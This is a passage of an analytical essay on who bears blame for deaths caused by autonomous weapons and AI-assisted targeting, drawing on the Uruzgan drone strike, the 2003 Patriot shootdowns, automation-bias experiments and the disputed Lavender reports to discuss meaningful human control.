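Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, goes further and argues that the people who launch an autonomous weapon can keep meaningful human control over it even when they can no longer see it or call it back. Wood says this control comes from limits people set in advance. Some are physical, such as a range of five miles, which prevents a weapon from attacking a city fifty miles away. Others are choices about where and when to use the weapon, which sensors it relies on, and what it must detect before it fires.

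Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander has knowingly taken that risk. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians could be inside. A person who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls the rifle, but uses that control negligently.

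Wood's argument convincingly answers the claim that nobody controls an autonomous weapon after launch. It also means that someone can be to blame even without a human in the loop. But a commander who has control is not necessarily at fault. If he took sensible precautions and the weapon hit the one bulldozer that was out at midnight, he may be as blameless as the people in Simpson and Müller's example. Wood also assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, and he requires users to be competent. The commander in his example knows about the bulldozers only because someone tested the weapon and passed on the results.

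### Weapons that keep learning

Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that most AI systems learn from fixed data and do not change once they are in use. Engineers can test such a system on known scenarios and find its weaknesses, and commanders can then judge whether it is reliable enough. A system with continual learning keeps updating itself from new data after deployment, so it may behave differently a month after it was tested. An enemy can make this worse by using camouflage and deception to distort the data the system learns from.

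This is the kind of machine Matthias had in mind, and the replies to his argument are weaker here because a commander cannot weigh an error rate that may have changed since anyone measured it. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute, holds that the ethical problem with AI is that its behaviour may be too unpredictable, not that machines lack responsibility. Wood's defence excludes weapons that learn in the field, and he says that forces probably ought not to deploy them at all. But the philosopher Seumas Miller argues that unpredictability need not rule out self-learning weapons under some restricted conditions.

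Even with these weapons, people choose whether to let them learn. A defence ministry could freeze the software before each mission and test every update. If it does not, its officials cannot claim to be surprised that the weapon changed, although they may not have foreseen how. They are to blame for a resulting death if they had no good reason to take that risk. The argument from unpredictability is strongest when they did have a good reason, for example because the enemy changed its tactics every week and a frozen system would have killed more civilians.

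### Two reported cases from Ukraine

Two incidents in the war in Ukraine may have involved weapons that attacked without anyone approving the target. Areej notes that neither weapon was learning in the field.

The first is a Ukrainian test with ten drones, a report of which surfaced on 10 June 2026. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) places the test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, the drones had no communications link and used onboard AI to identify and attack targets. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers, at least two according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The account of how the drones chose their targets comes from Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in the reputation of drones, and it does not establish that they worked as he described.

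If he is right, the test did not cause a wrongful death with no one to blame, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets. But Kokhanovskyy also said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". That suggests the drones might also have killed a civilian or a soldier who was surrendering. Whoever chose the area and launched the drones could have foreseen such a death and would have been responsible for it.

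In the second incident, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras in the drone, but apparently no antenna for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded from this that it had been fully autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

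The deaths and the contents of the wreckage are better established than the drone's instructions. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it hit, but it does not show whether the software picked out the tanks by itself or people had loaded the filling station's location. If people had loaded the location, the drone was closer to a cruise missile, which Sparrow's argument does not cover.

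Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. Perhaps nobody did, but people can be to blame for deaths they did not intend. If his account is correct, someone sent an explosive drone with experimental guidance to blow up propane tanks with civilians nearby. That could easily have killed people even if the drone had worked perfectly, so the danger was predictable even though nobody could predict the drone's exact path.

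A human in the loop would probably not have saved the three civilians. An officer could have approved the tanks as a target, and the drone would still have hit the building. In the Bakhmut test, by contrast, an operator with a working video link might have noticed a soldier with his hands up and called off the attack.

### When a person approves each attack

Requiring a person to approve each attack answers part of the argument. That person can refuse, so someone controls whether the attack happens. But approving an attack does not give them any knowledge they lacked. If they rely on software to identify the target, the software's recommendation is now the unpredictable part.

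In 2007, Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem of having no one to blame in the short to medium term, but that militaries would come under pressure to drop the requirement because combat was getting faster and the enemy could jam the link to the operator. He added that a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and displays icons marking each aircraft as friend or foe. If the icon is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame.

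Matthias doubts that a human checker can solve the problem. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if every machine had an expert beside it, he says, nobody would need the machine. This overlooks that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Software might search a hundred thousand phones and suggest five, and an analyst could then spend a day on each. If the analyst has independent evidence and time to examine it, human approval defeats the argument that the software creates a gap in responsibility, because a wrong identification is then either the analyst's fault or an honest mistake of the kind people made before there was any software.

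Wood is more worried about decision-support software than about autonomous weapons. People who launch an autonomous weapon have to think beforehand about the target, the bystanders and the weapon's limits, and he says the weapon then extends their will. With decision support, the machine's recommendation often comes first, and people tend to defer to it. Wood calls this "will-offloading" and says people who simply defer become "meat-robots pressing buttons", even though they make every final decision to strike.

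The warning is useful, but the comparison is uneven. Wood compares a careful, well-informed user of autonomous weapons with a careless, poorly informed user of decision support. A commander could also launch an autonomous weapon without thinking, and an analyst could treat a recommendation as a lead to investigate. Wood accepts that design and training can greatly affect how people use decision support. His distinction therefore depends more on how people use a system than on whether they approve each attack.

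In the invented car strike, the commander could refuse to approve the attack but could not tell the electrician from the bomb-maker. Suppose tests had shown that one phone match in ten was wrong, and his staff had told him. By approving the strike, he would have knowingly accepted a one in ten chance of killing an innocent man and anyone travelling with him. He would be to blame if the military advantage did not justify that risk. If nobody told him the figure, he could have asked, and an officer is usually careless if he approves a killing without asking how reliable the identification is. If he asked and his staff gave him a false figure, the blame shifts to them.

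He has a better excuse if no reliable figure existed. The software might have updated itself the night before, or nobody might ever have tested it on people who visit many houses for work. He could still have refused to strike based on an untested match, but with the car twenty minutes from a town, he may have thought refusing was dangerous too. These circumstances may excuse him, but not whoever put the software into service without testing it.

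## Whether distance weakens responsibility

The commander in the car strike could have given his order from the next valley or from another continent. Critics of drones think the difference matters, because people who kill from far away seem less answerable than soldiers who face the enemy. But "distance" can mean at least four things:

- Physical distance: the miles between the attacker and the people who die.
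- Safety: nobody at the target can shoot back.
- Emotional detachment: the attacker feels little about killing.
- Dependence on sensors: the attacker knows only what cameras, intercepted signals and other people's reports convey.

Distance from the target and safety from attack often occur together, but they don't have to. A field gun's crew may be fifteen miles from its target and still come under fire, while an executioner is safe standing next to the prisoner.

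### Miles and safety

Physical distance alone makes no difference to blame. Someone who posts poisoned chocolates to another country is as guilty of murder as someone who hands them across a table. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a similar view of the law in a 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He wrote that a missile fired from a drone is no different from a soldier's gun or a missile fired from a helicopter, and that the legal question is always whether the particular use was lawful.

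Distance takes away some options. A soldier at a roadblock can wave a car down, fire a warning shot or search the boot, but a drone crew on its own can do little except watch or attack. That may excuse the crew, but not an officer who sent a drone when a patrol could safely have stopped the car. Alston argued that US forces should make arrests instead of carrying out drone strikes wherever they can.

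He was more worried that drones let a state kill without risking its own forces. He expected this safety to tempt politicians and commanders to interpret the limits on who may be killed too loosely. This is a prediction about how often leaders will do wrong, and those who give in to the temptation are still to blame.

Some critics argue that soldiers may kill one another only because each threatens the other, so a person who faces no risk loses that permission. If so, much bombing and artillery fire would also be wrong. Even if the argument is right, it makes the person who kills without risk more blameworthy, so it cannot explain how a death could leave nobody to blame.

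A drone crew's safety also removes an excuse for mistakes. A soldier with three seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb may make a mistake out of fear, and most people would forgive him more readily than someone who could have waited. The drone crew's lives don't depend on a quick decision, although the lives of the troops they support may.

### The "PlayStation" warning

Alston also saw a risk that crews who work through screens, thousands of miles from the fighting, would develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing. He asked states to train these crews to respect the law of war. *Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) quotes critics who were more certain. Royakkers and van Est described drone operators as "cubicle warriors" who are not fully aware that the blips they target are human beings, and Laurie Calhoun saw no real difference between killing by drone and playing a video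 game.

Campo, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, interviewed more than a hundred members of American drone crews who had killed people remotely. All of them rejected the comparison of their work to video games. After their first kill, 94 per cent had an emotional, social or cognitive response, and about a third reported negative emotions. Former fighter and bomber pilots reported these least often, at 10 per cent, compared with 37 per cent of those who had never flown a crewed aircraft or deployed to a war. Screens alone therefore don't seem to make people numb.

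One reason may be how much crews see. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of Reaper crews, discusses the "visual intimacy" of watching a target closely from far away. The camera also stays on the target after the missile lands. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes an operator who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper and was surprised that his body reacted the same way.

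Researchers have also compared rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. *Drone Personnel* (2017) reports two studies of pilots, one by Otto and Webber and one by Chappelle and McDonald. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) uses enlisted soldiers' personnel and medical records from 2012 to 2014.

| Study | People compared | Result |
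|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber | 709 US drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft | One drone pilot in 12 had a diagnosis or counselling in 2003–2011; no significant difference in rates of diagnosis |
| Chappelle and McDonald | 670 drone pilots and 751 pilots of crewed aircraft | 5% of drone pilots at high risk of PTSD, against 1% |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 drone operators and about 676,000 other enlisted US soldiers | PTSD diagnosis in 3.26% of drone operators, against 6.87% |

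The results differ partly because Chappelle and McDonald looked at symptoms, while the other two studies relied largely on what doctors had recorded. Nelson and colleagues compared drone operators with the rest of the enlisted army, including infantry who had been in much more danger. After adjusting for combat experience, age and other factors, they still found that drone operators had a 34 per cent lower risk of diagnosis. But doctors had screened the drone operators less often, and the operators who did take the test scored about the same as other soldiers. The question is still open enough that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study how flying drones in combat affects mental health, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026).

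Moral injury bears more directly on responsibility than PTSD does. It is the guilt, shame or anger that people can feel after they do or witness something that violates their moral beliefs, or after others betray them. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, August 2026) presents data on about 370 serving drone personnel. Of the events they had watched on screen, those that involved non-combatants or made them feel responsible were most strongly linked to moral injury. The slides give no figure for how common moral injury is, and the researchers note that the worst affected may already have left the service.

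Ukrainian operators give similar accounts, though they are defending their own country and many fly from positions near the front. One veteran in Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life* (2026) said flying a drone felt physical and nothing like a computer game. Veteran Hub's summary (2026) adds that some operators distanced themselves mentally from the fighting as a psychological defence. By contrast, nine leading pilots told Kyiv Post in *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) that they sleep well and regard their hits as necessary defence.

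None of this shows who deserves blame, and rates of distress are weak evidence of how careful crews are, because a pilot can lose sleep over a justified strike or sleep soundly after a reckless one. Campo's interviews are better evidence of care. Twenty-two interviewees described missions in which they had orders to strike, felt that something was wrong and pressed for a different course. They were convinced that civilians would otherwise almost certainly have died or that the strike would have done other unintended damage. However, Campo had only their word for it, and crews who should have hesitated but didn't may never have realised it.

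### The Uruzgan strike

Dependence on sensors can change who is to blame, because it limits what the attacker can know. Alston thought that a drone team might understand local life even less well than ground troops, who often struggle to get reliable information. But a drone can watch the same people for hours. Before an American strike in Afghanistan in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of people for hours and still understood poorly what they saw.

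Before dawn on 21 February, helicopters carried US special forces and Afghan soldiers to Khod, a village in Uruzgan province. Three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were travelling through the area. A Predator drone followed them, flown from Nevada by a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. In Florida, a team of image analysts called screeners watched the same video. One analyst watched the screen while another typed up conclusions and sent them to the crew by text chat, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*. The pilot talked by radio to an air controller on the ground, who worked beside the ground force commander responsible for deciding whether to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) says Americans tracked the convoy for more than four hours.

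In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published in Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night from the investigation file. At 5:34 the crew and the screeners saw what might have been a rifle, and the pilot immediately radioed this to the ground. Two minutes later the screeners reported a child, and soon afterwards two. The sensor operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When he passed the report on, he changed it to "two possible children". Because the crew thought it had seen a scuffle in the back of a truck, the pilot told the controller at 5:41, without consulting the screeners, that the men might be using human shields.

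The crew interpreted almost everything that followed as hostile. When the vehicles struggled to cross a river, the pilot hoped the passengers would drown. The sensor operator took the passengers' dawn prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew supposed they had left them in the vehicles.

Shortly before seven, two American jets flew over and the convoy turned west, away from its route towards Khod. The controller suggested that it was trying either to outflank the soldiers or to avoid them. At 7:10 the screeners told the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking". The mission intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and the crew never passed the screeners' assessment to the ground force. At dawn prayers the convoy had been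 six or seven kilometres from the nearest soldiers. By about 7:20 the pilot estimated that it was around eleven kilometres away, but he told the controller that the road was turning back south, towards the soldiers.

After 7:30 the pilot reported that the screeners had counted 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children among the passengers. The screeners had missed the women, one of whom later described men and women getting out to pray. The controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator guessed about 12, and the pilot told the controller that they were in their early teens. The screeners then changed their count to a single adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

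The special forces' headquarters in Kandahar had the drone video on a giant screen and could have corrected the mistake. But the captain in charge overnight had been in the post for three weeks, and he didn't wake the senior officers. The captain who relieved him noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched a military lawyer. At 8:20, soon after the lawyer arrived, a colonel at Bagram rang Kandahar. He gave no direct order, but the officer who took the call understood him to want an attack.

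The ground force commander had requested helicopters as a precaution, but by the time the request reached their crews, it described troops already in combat. The helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the convoy, CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) puts the death toll at 15 to 23.

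Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the ground force commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed poorly functioning command posts and the drone crew, whose reporting he called "inaccurate and unprofessional," as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. The crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles held civilians, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

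General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. These were administrative measures, not criminal penalties. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The US Air Force (2010) said the report had found problems among ground and air units, including special operations forces and the command centres in Afghanistan.

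### Whether distance caused the mistake

Reliance on the camera contributed to the error. The drone was flying at about 14,000 feet, much of the time in the dark, and the pilot admitted to his crew that he couldn't tell whether the vehicles were turning south. But the screeners were also in the United States and had the same video, and they still spotted children and realised that the convoy was leaving. The crew was much more committed to an attack. The crew could also keep the screeners' assessment from the controller because the screeners had no direct line to him, which the military could have given them without changing the drone.

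People much closer to the convoy made the same mistake. Afghan soldiers at Khod told the Americans that nobody came down from there at night with lights on, and that they had seen vehicles bring reinforcements that way before. The controller on the ground was the first to suggest a flanking manoeuvre. The ground force commander had asked for helicopters because he thought their crews could identify people much better than a jet pilot at 15,000 feet, but those crews arrived believing that a dozen men they knew were about to be overrun.

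The drone crew's contempt for the passengers gives Alston's warning some support. But the crew was not indifferent to the fighting. The pilot told investigators that he was trying to make the safest calls for the soldiers on the ground. Campo found that nothing moved drone crews more than the safety of friendly troops, even though the crews had never met them. An emotionally involved crew may therefore be quicker to see a threat and less willing to accept that there isn't one.

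Distance divided the knowledge among several groups, and each group is responsible for what it did with what it knew. The crew can't use its distance as an excuse for withholding the screeners' assessment, because it had that assessment in writing. The ground force commander has a better excuse, since he never received it. But his controller knew that at least one adolescent was in the convoy, and the commander could have waited for the vehicles to come within sight of Khod, as he had planned.

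Distance also helps explain why the public knows so much about the strike. The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript of the crew's conversations under freedom of information law, and the Pentagon released the investigation file in 28 parts as DOD's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). Soldiers on foot who talk themselves into a similar mistake seldom leave a transcript. Remote killing can look more callous than close-range killing partly because outsiders can read what the crew said.

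### Mistakes at close range

Troops on the ground also kill the wrong people. After his mission to Afghanistan, Alston wrote that international forces had too often based raids and crewed airstrikes on faulty intelligence, because they were too credulous or knew too little about local customs. Gregory mentions that, two weeks before Uruzgan, the military lawyer in Kandahar had dealt with civilian casualties after a combat patrol returned fire in an incident at a residential compound.

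Suppose the electrician from the car strike had instead driven up to a roadblock at night. A soldier signals him to stop, but the electrician misunderstands and keeps coming, and the soldier shoots him from thirty metres. The soldier saw the car with his own eyes, yet he knew less about it than a drone crew would after watching it for an hour. He also had three seconds to decide and good reason to be afraid, so he may well be blameless. The officer who set up the roadblock may be to blame if it lacked lights or a clear sign, but if the officer did everything properly, this death could also leave no one to blame.

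Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study of Afghanistan in 2010–11 which found that drones were ten times more likely than crewed strike aircraft to cause civilian casualties. This is evidence against the claim that long observation makes drone strikes safer. But the difference may partly reflect different missions, and the comparison doesn't include soldiers on foot. Jet pilots also attack from far away and rely on sensors, so dependence on a camera can't explain the whole difference.

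The drone crew in the car strike fired the missile, intended to kill the driver and caused four deaths, and all of this would still be true if they had been flying a jet overhead. Distance affected how much they could see, what they risked by waiting and perhaps how readily their commander sent them. The pilot was in no danger and had some time before the car reached the town, so he has less excuse than the soldier at the roadblock for not asking who was in the back seat.

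## When a human in the loop has real control

A person who must approve every attack can prevent one, but can't use that power well without knowing which attacks to refuse. Campaigners and diplomats call having both the power and the knowledge "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, coined the phrase and explained it in a 2013 paper on British policy. A defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet in its doctrine, the Ministry of Defence called it only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. Article 36 objected that setting some limits on a machine's mission, which somebody always does, is not enough to count as control.

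### What the standard requires

Article 36 set three requirements for each individual attack:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects, and know why anyone suggested this particular target.
- Action: a person does something deliberate to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

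Article 36 (2016) later added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people must make timely judgements and have some chance to intervene afterwards. It also held that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not control the attack. The standard therefore applies to an officer hurrying through a list of recommendations as well as to an autonomous weapon.

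The words "individual attacks" matter because a commander who judges only the expected results of a whole campaign could authorise many strikes that would each be unlawful. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without this qualifier. Some people took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems in general. A government can truthfully claim that kind of control even if nobody looked closely at the target of a particular strike.

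The definition of real control should not include accountability. An officer's control over an attack depends on what he knew and could do beforehand, so it can't disappear just because the air force later closes its investigation. If blame required control, and control required accountability, a military could make its officers blameless by never investigating them.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. In the car strike, the military wanted to kill a bomb-maker and spare bystanders. But the software responded only to where phones had been, so it would have given the electrician's phone the same score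 even if he had been mending generators in full view of the street.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands, or could understand, what it can do and who can see that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. In the car strike, the analyst lacked that understanding and the contractor had no part in the decision to fire. The strike therefore meets the condition only if someone else, such as the senior officer who put the software into service, could have understood its weaknesses.

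Neither condition requires a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon that reliably held its fire when soldiers surrendered would track its users' reasons better than an officer who approved targets without reading the files.

### A checklist for the person who approves

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) looked at the same problem in civilian settings such as factories and university admissions. They argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. The first three, they say, also make someone morally responsible. A reviewer who lacks the means to prevent a wrongful strike therefore cannot fairly be blamed for letting it through.

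Read strictly, this is too generous to a reviewer who lacks knowledge because he never opened the file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording, which includes people who could have understood, handles him better. With that correction, the conditions suggest four things that an approving officer needs from the military:

- Power to stop the attack. A refusal has to prevent the strike. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that everyone ignores by default.
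- Information independent of the machine. The officer needs evidence that could show the recommendation to be wrong, and needs to know how often such recommendations are wrong.
- Time. The officer must be able to examine that evidence while still alert, which depends on the length of the shift as well as the minutes per target.
- Freedom to refuse. Saying no must not damage the officer's career, and the officer should not also have the job of producing as many targets as possible. Even paperwork can discourage refusals, because someone who has to justify each one in a report may let doubtful cases pass.

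An officer who has all four and still waves a bad target through, out of laziness or contempt, is plainly to blame.

The commander in the car strike mainly lacked independent information. He had enough time, twenty minutes, to telephone somebody who knew the two houses, but all the evidence in his summary came from the phone match, so he could have reread it repeatedly without finding the mistake. Longo similarly argues that people have meaningful control over drone swarms only if they can understand, contest and answer for what the system does.

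### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show what happens when people supervise a weapon without these conditions. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and units habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

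According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had no direct link to its headquarters, so the crew had little to go on besides the machine's classification. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on preparing them for false alarms. They could have held fire, but they believed a missile was coming at them.

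In the second case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without ordering anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough to fire them. The supervisors had real power to stop the attack only if they understood what their order would do.

People can also make a fatal mistake by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Reviewers therefore need evidence that helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones, rather than a habit of distrust.

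### Experiments on machine advice

Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean excessive trust in a machine's output and "algorithm aversion" to mean unjustified distrust of it. In a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people take advice. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

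Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That may be so, but changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to an adviser. The survey also dates from 2022, and the public has had much more contact with AI since then.

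Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had been shown with. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and its responses were in fact random.

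When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. In those trials, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their minds in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent of those with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

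Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task was nothing like real target identification and that they did not test soldiers. They also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred to a confident colleague just as often. People who were unsure made most of the reversals. In the laboratory, participants who reversed their decisions had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not.

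Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to those who will do this work. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the 2022 survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians when the AI was wrong.

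Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A military would want its officers to behave like the cadets, but this helps only if someone has tested the software and tells the officer the result.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' better judgement. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. But the academy selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, so the cause is uncertain. The study also did not test officers working through a queue of real targets.

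The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure counts everyone who did not switch to match correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so it may overstate algorithm aversion.

The cadets' 8 per cent and the 58 per cent in Holbrook's laboratory are not directly comparable. Holbrook's figure covers only disagreements, while the cadets' figure also covers cases in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. Even so, the gap is large, most likely because the cadets could check the aircraft and the guide in front of them, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer who approves a phone match without other evidence is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

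*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, is more reassuring. Participants who received a robot's advice often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. However, people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. The study also concerned moral advice, and an officer who would never let a computer decide whether a strike is worth three civilian lives might still trust it to identify who is in the car.

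### Lavender

The most disputed real case of human approval concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

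According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. Those Lavender marked by mistake reportedly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people using a militant's old phone.

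The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Citing a *Washington Post* report from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also call the claim that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect" and write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

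Parts of the two accounts are compatible. The military described its rules and the officers described what they did, and staff under pressure can ignore a rule requiring independent checks. A database can also rank people. But no public record shows how many strikes followed a 20-second review, or whether other staff made further checks before the aircraft took off. It is also unclear what the officers counted as an error, or whether a rate measured on a few hundred names held for the rest. The 20-second review time and the 10 per cent error rate therefore rest on insiders' testimony, which deserves to be taken seriously but which outsiders have not been able to confirm.

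Whichever side is right in the dispute over seconds, a person still decided how high a score, or how much confidence, was enough to put a name on the list. A lower threshold adds more names and usually more mistakes, and the officer who sets it can have a sample checked to estimate how many.

### How long a proper review takes

Suppose software nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, which is the same proportion that Abraham's sources reported. Suppose also, using invented catch rates, that a 20-second review catches 5 per cent of the errors and a 30-minute review catches 60 per cent, and that neither rejects any correct nominations.

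| | 20 seconds each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets caught | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong targets approved | 95 | 40 |
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 500 hours |
| Staff needed to finish within a day | 1 | 21, working round the clock |

With eight-hour shifts, the slower review would need 63 trained people. That is a large staff, but the extra 494 hours of work would prevent 55 wrongful approvals, or one for every nine hours. Few commanders would openly say that nine hours of an officer's time is too much to avoid killing the wrong man and anyone with him.

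A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks makes a related calculation about the American war with Iran, in which the Maven system helped generate and rank targets. The widely cited pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision if one person reviews every target in turn. With 21 reviewers working in parallel, each target could have half an hour, as in the table. A commander who insists on approving every strike personally would still be a bottleneck, and some targets move before anyone can finish reviewing them. But for a building on a target list, the time available depends mostly on how many reviewers the military assigns and how many targets it wants to hit that day.

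Extra time also helps little without extra evidence. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes looking at the same score and map will probably catch few more errors than one who spends 20 seconds. To reach anything like 60 per cent, reviewers would need the original intercepts, a second source, or somebody who knows the neighbourhood.

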